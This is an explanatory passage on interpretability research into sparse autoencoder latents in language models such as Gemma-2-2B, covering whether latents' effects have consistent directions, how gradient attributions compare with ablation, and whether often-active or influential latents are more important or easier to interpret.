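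The researchers studied three SAEs at one layer of Gemma-2-2B. They distinguished latents that help recall facts, such as a city's country, from latents that help with operations on the prompt, such as copying a word. For facts, only 25 of the 10,632 latents with enough data had a single consistent direction. About 14% to 36% of the fact latents, depending on the SAE, had effects that varied within a few dimensions. For operations on the prompt, the researchers selected latents 239 times and found a consistent direction in three cases.

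A latent can be important even if its direction is inconsistent. In one task, the model had to match words in a query to a label given earlier in the prompt. Removing nine latents together lowered accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine others with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average.

A latent can do the same job in two prompts even when its effects lie in different directions in the space of token scores. Suppose a latent helps the model copy a word, which is "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. Removing it lowers the score of "apple" in the first prompt and of "car" in the second. Its attribution would be positive in both prompts if the target is the right answer, but close to zero in the second if the target is always "apple".

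This is one reason to compute a gradient for each prompt, and not to rely on a single neutral prompt the way the output score does. When Guo and colleagues used the average gradient from similar prompts instead of each prompt's own, the error in predicting ablations rose from 0.009 to 0.032 in Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 0.082 to 0.091 in Gemma-2-9B.

The test is strict, however, because it compares changes across the whole vocabulary. A latent might reliably make one word more likely and still fail because its effects on thousands of other words vary. Many latents also fit none of the patterns Hoang and colleagues tested for. This was true of 159 of the 239 selections for prompt-dependent tasks.

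### Do frequently active latents matter more?

How often a latent is active is easy to measure but poorly predicts the size of its effect. Suppose one latent is active on half of all prompts and changes a score by 0.1 each time, while another is active on 1% of prompts and changes it by 4. Their average effects over all prompts are similar, at 0.05 and 0.04, but the rarer latent has 40 times the effect when it is active.

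Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, compared how often latents were active with how important they were in 20 SAEs of four types. They called a latent causal if its average attribution, ignoring the sign, was above a cutoff. Rarely active latents were more likely to be causal in three of the four types, with rank correlations between −0.70 and −0.10, but the reverse was true in TopK SAEs, with a correlation of 0.74. Across all 20 SAEs, the correlation was 0.24, below the standard of 0.70 that the researchers had set in advance.

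"Causal" here means a high attribution, which may not predict the effect of removing a latent. In a separate check on Gemma-2-2B, attributions had a rank correlation of 0.84 with activation patching, but only 0.36 with the effect of setting latents to zero and 0.19 with that of setting them to their average. Rare latents might therefore look less important in an ablation test.

Choosing latents well may matter more in larger dictionaries. When Sarkar and Deka compared SAEs for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a dictionary 64 times larger had 15.6 times as many latents that were active at least occasionally, but only 4.35 times as many above the attribution cutoff. The second figure depends on the cutoff, and rose to 21 when the cutoff was a tenth as high.

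### A strong effect doesn't show a single meaning

Choosing directions by their effect can favor mixtures. Suppose a layer represents cats and cars along two perpendicular directions, and an output is the sum of the activations along them. Moving the activations by 1 along either direction raises the output by 1, but moving them by 1 along the mixed direction, (0.71, 0.71), raises it by 1.41. A ranking by effect would put the mixture first, and the gradient would predict its effect perfectly.

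The same applies to a polysemantic neuron. Removing one that responds to both cats and cars could strongly affect both classes' scores, so its large attributions would show that the network uses it, but not that it represents one thing. Sarkar and Deka found no sign that influential latents are easier to interpret. A language model rated the 20 latents with the highest attributions 0.15 points less coherent than 20 others on a five-point scale. The sample is too small to rule out a modest difference either way.

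A latent can have different effects without having several meanings. Hoang and colleagues point out that effects can fall into separate groups because the prompts use different templates or because the latent is active at different positions. The copying latent, for example, changes a different word each time but has only one function.
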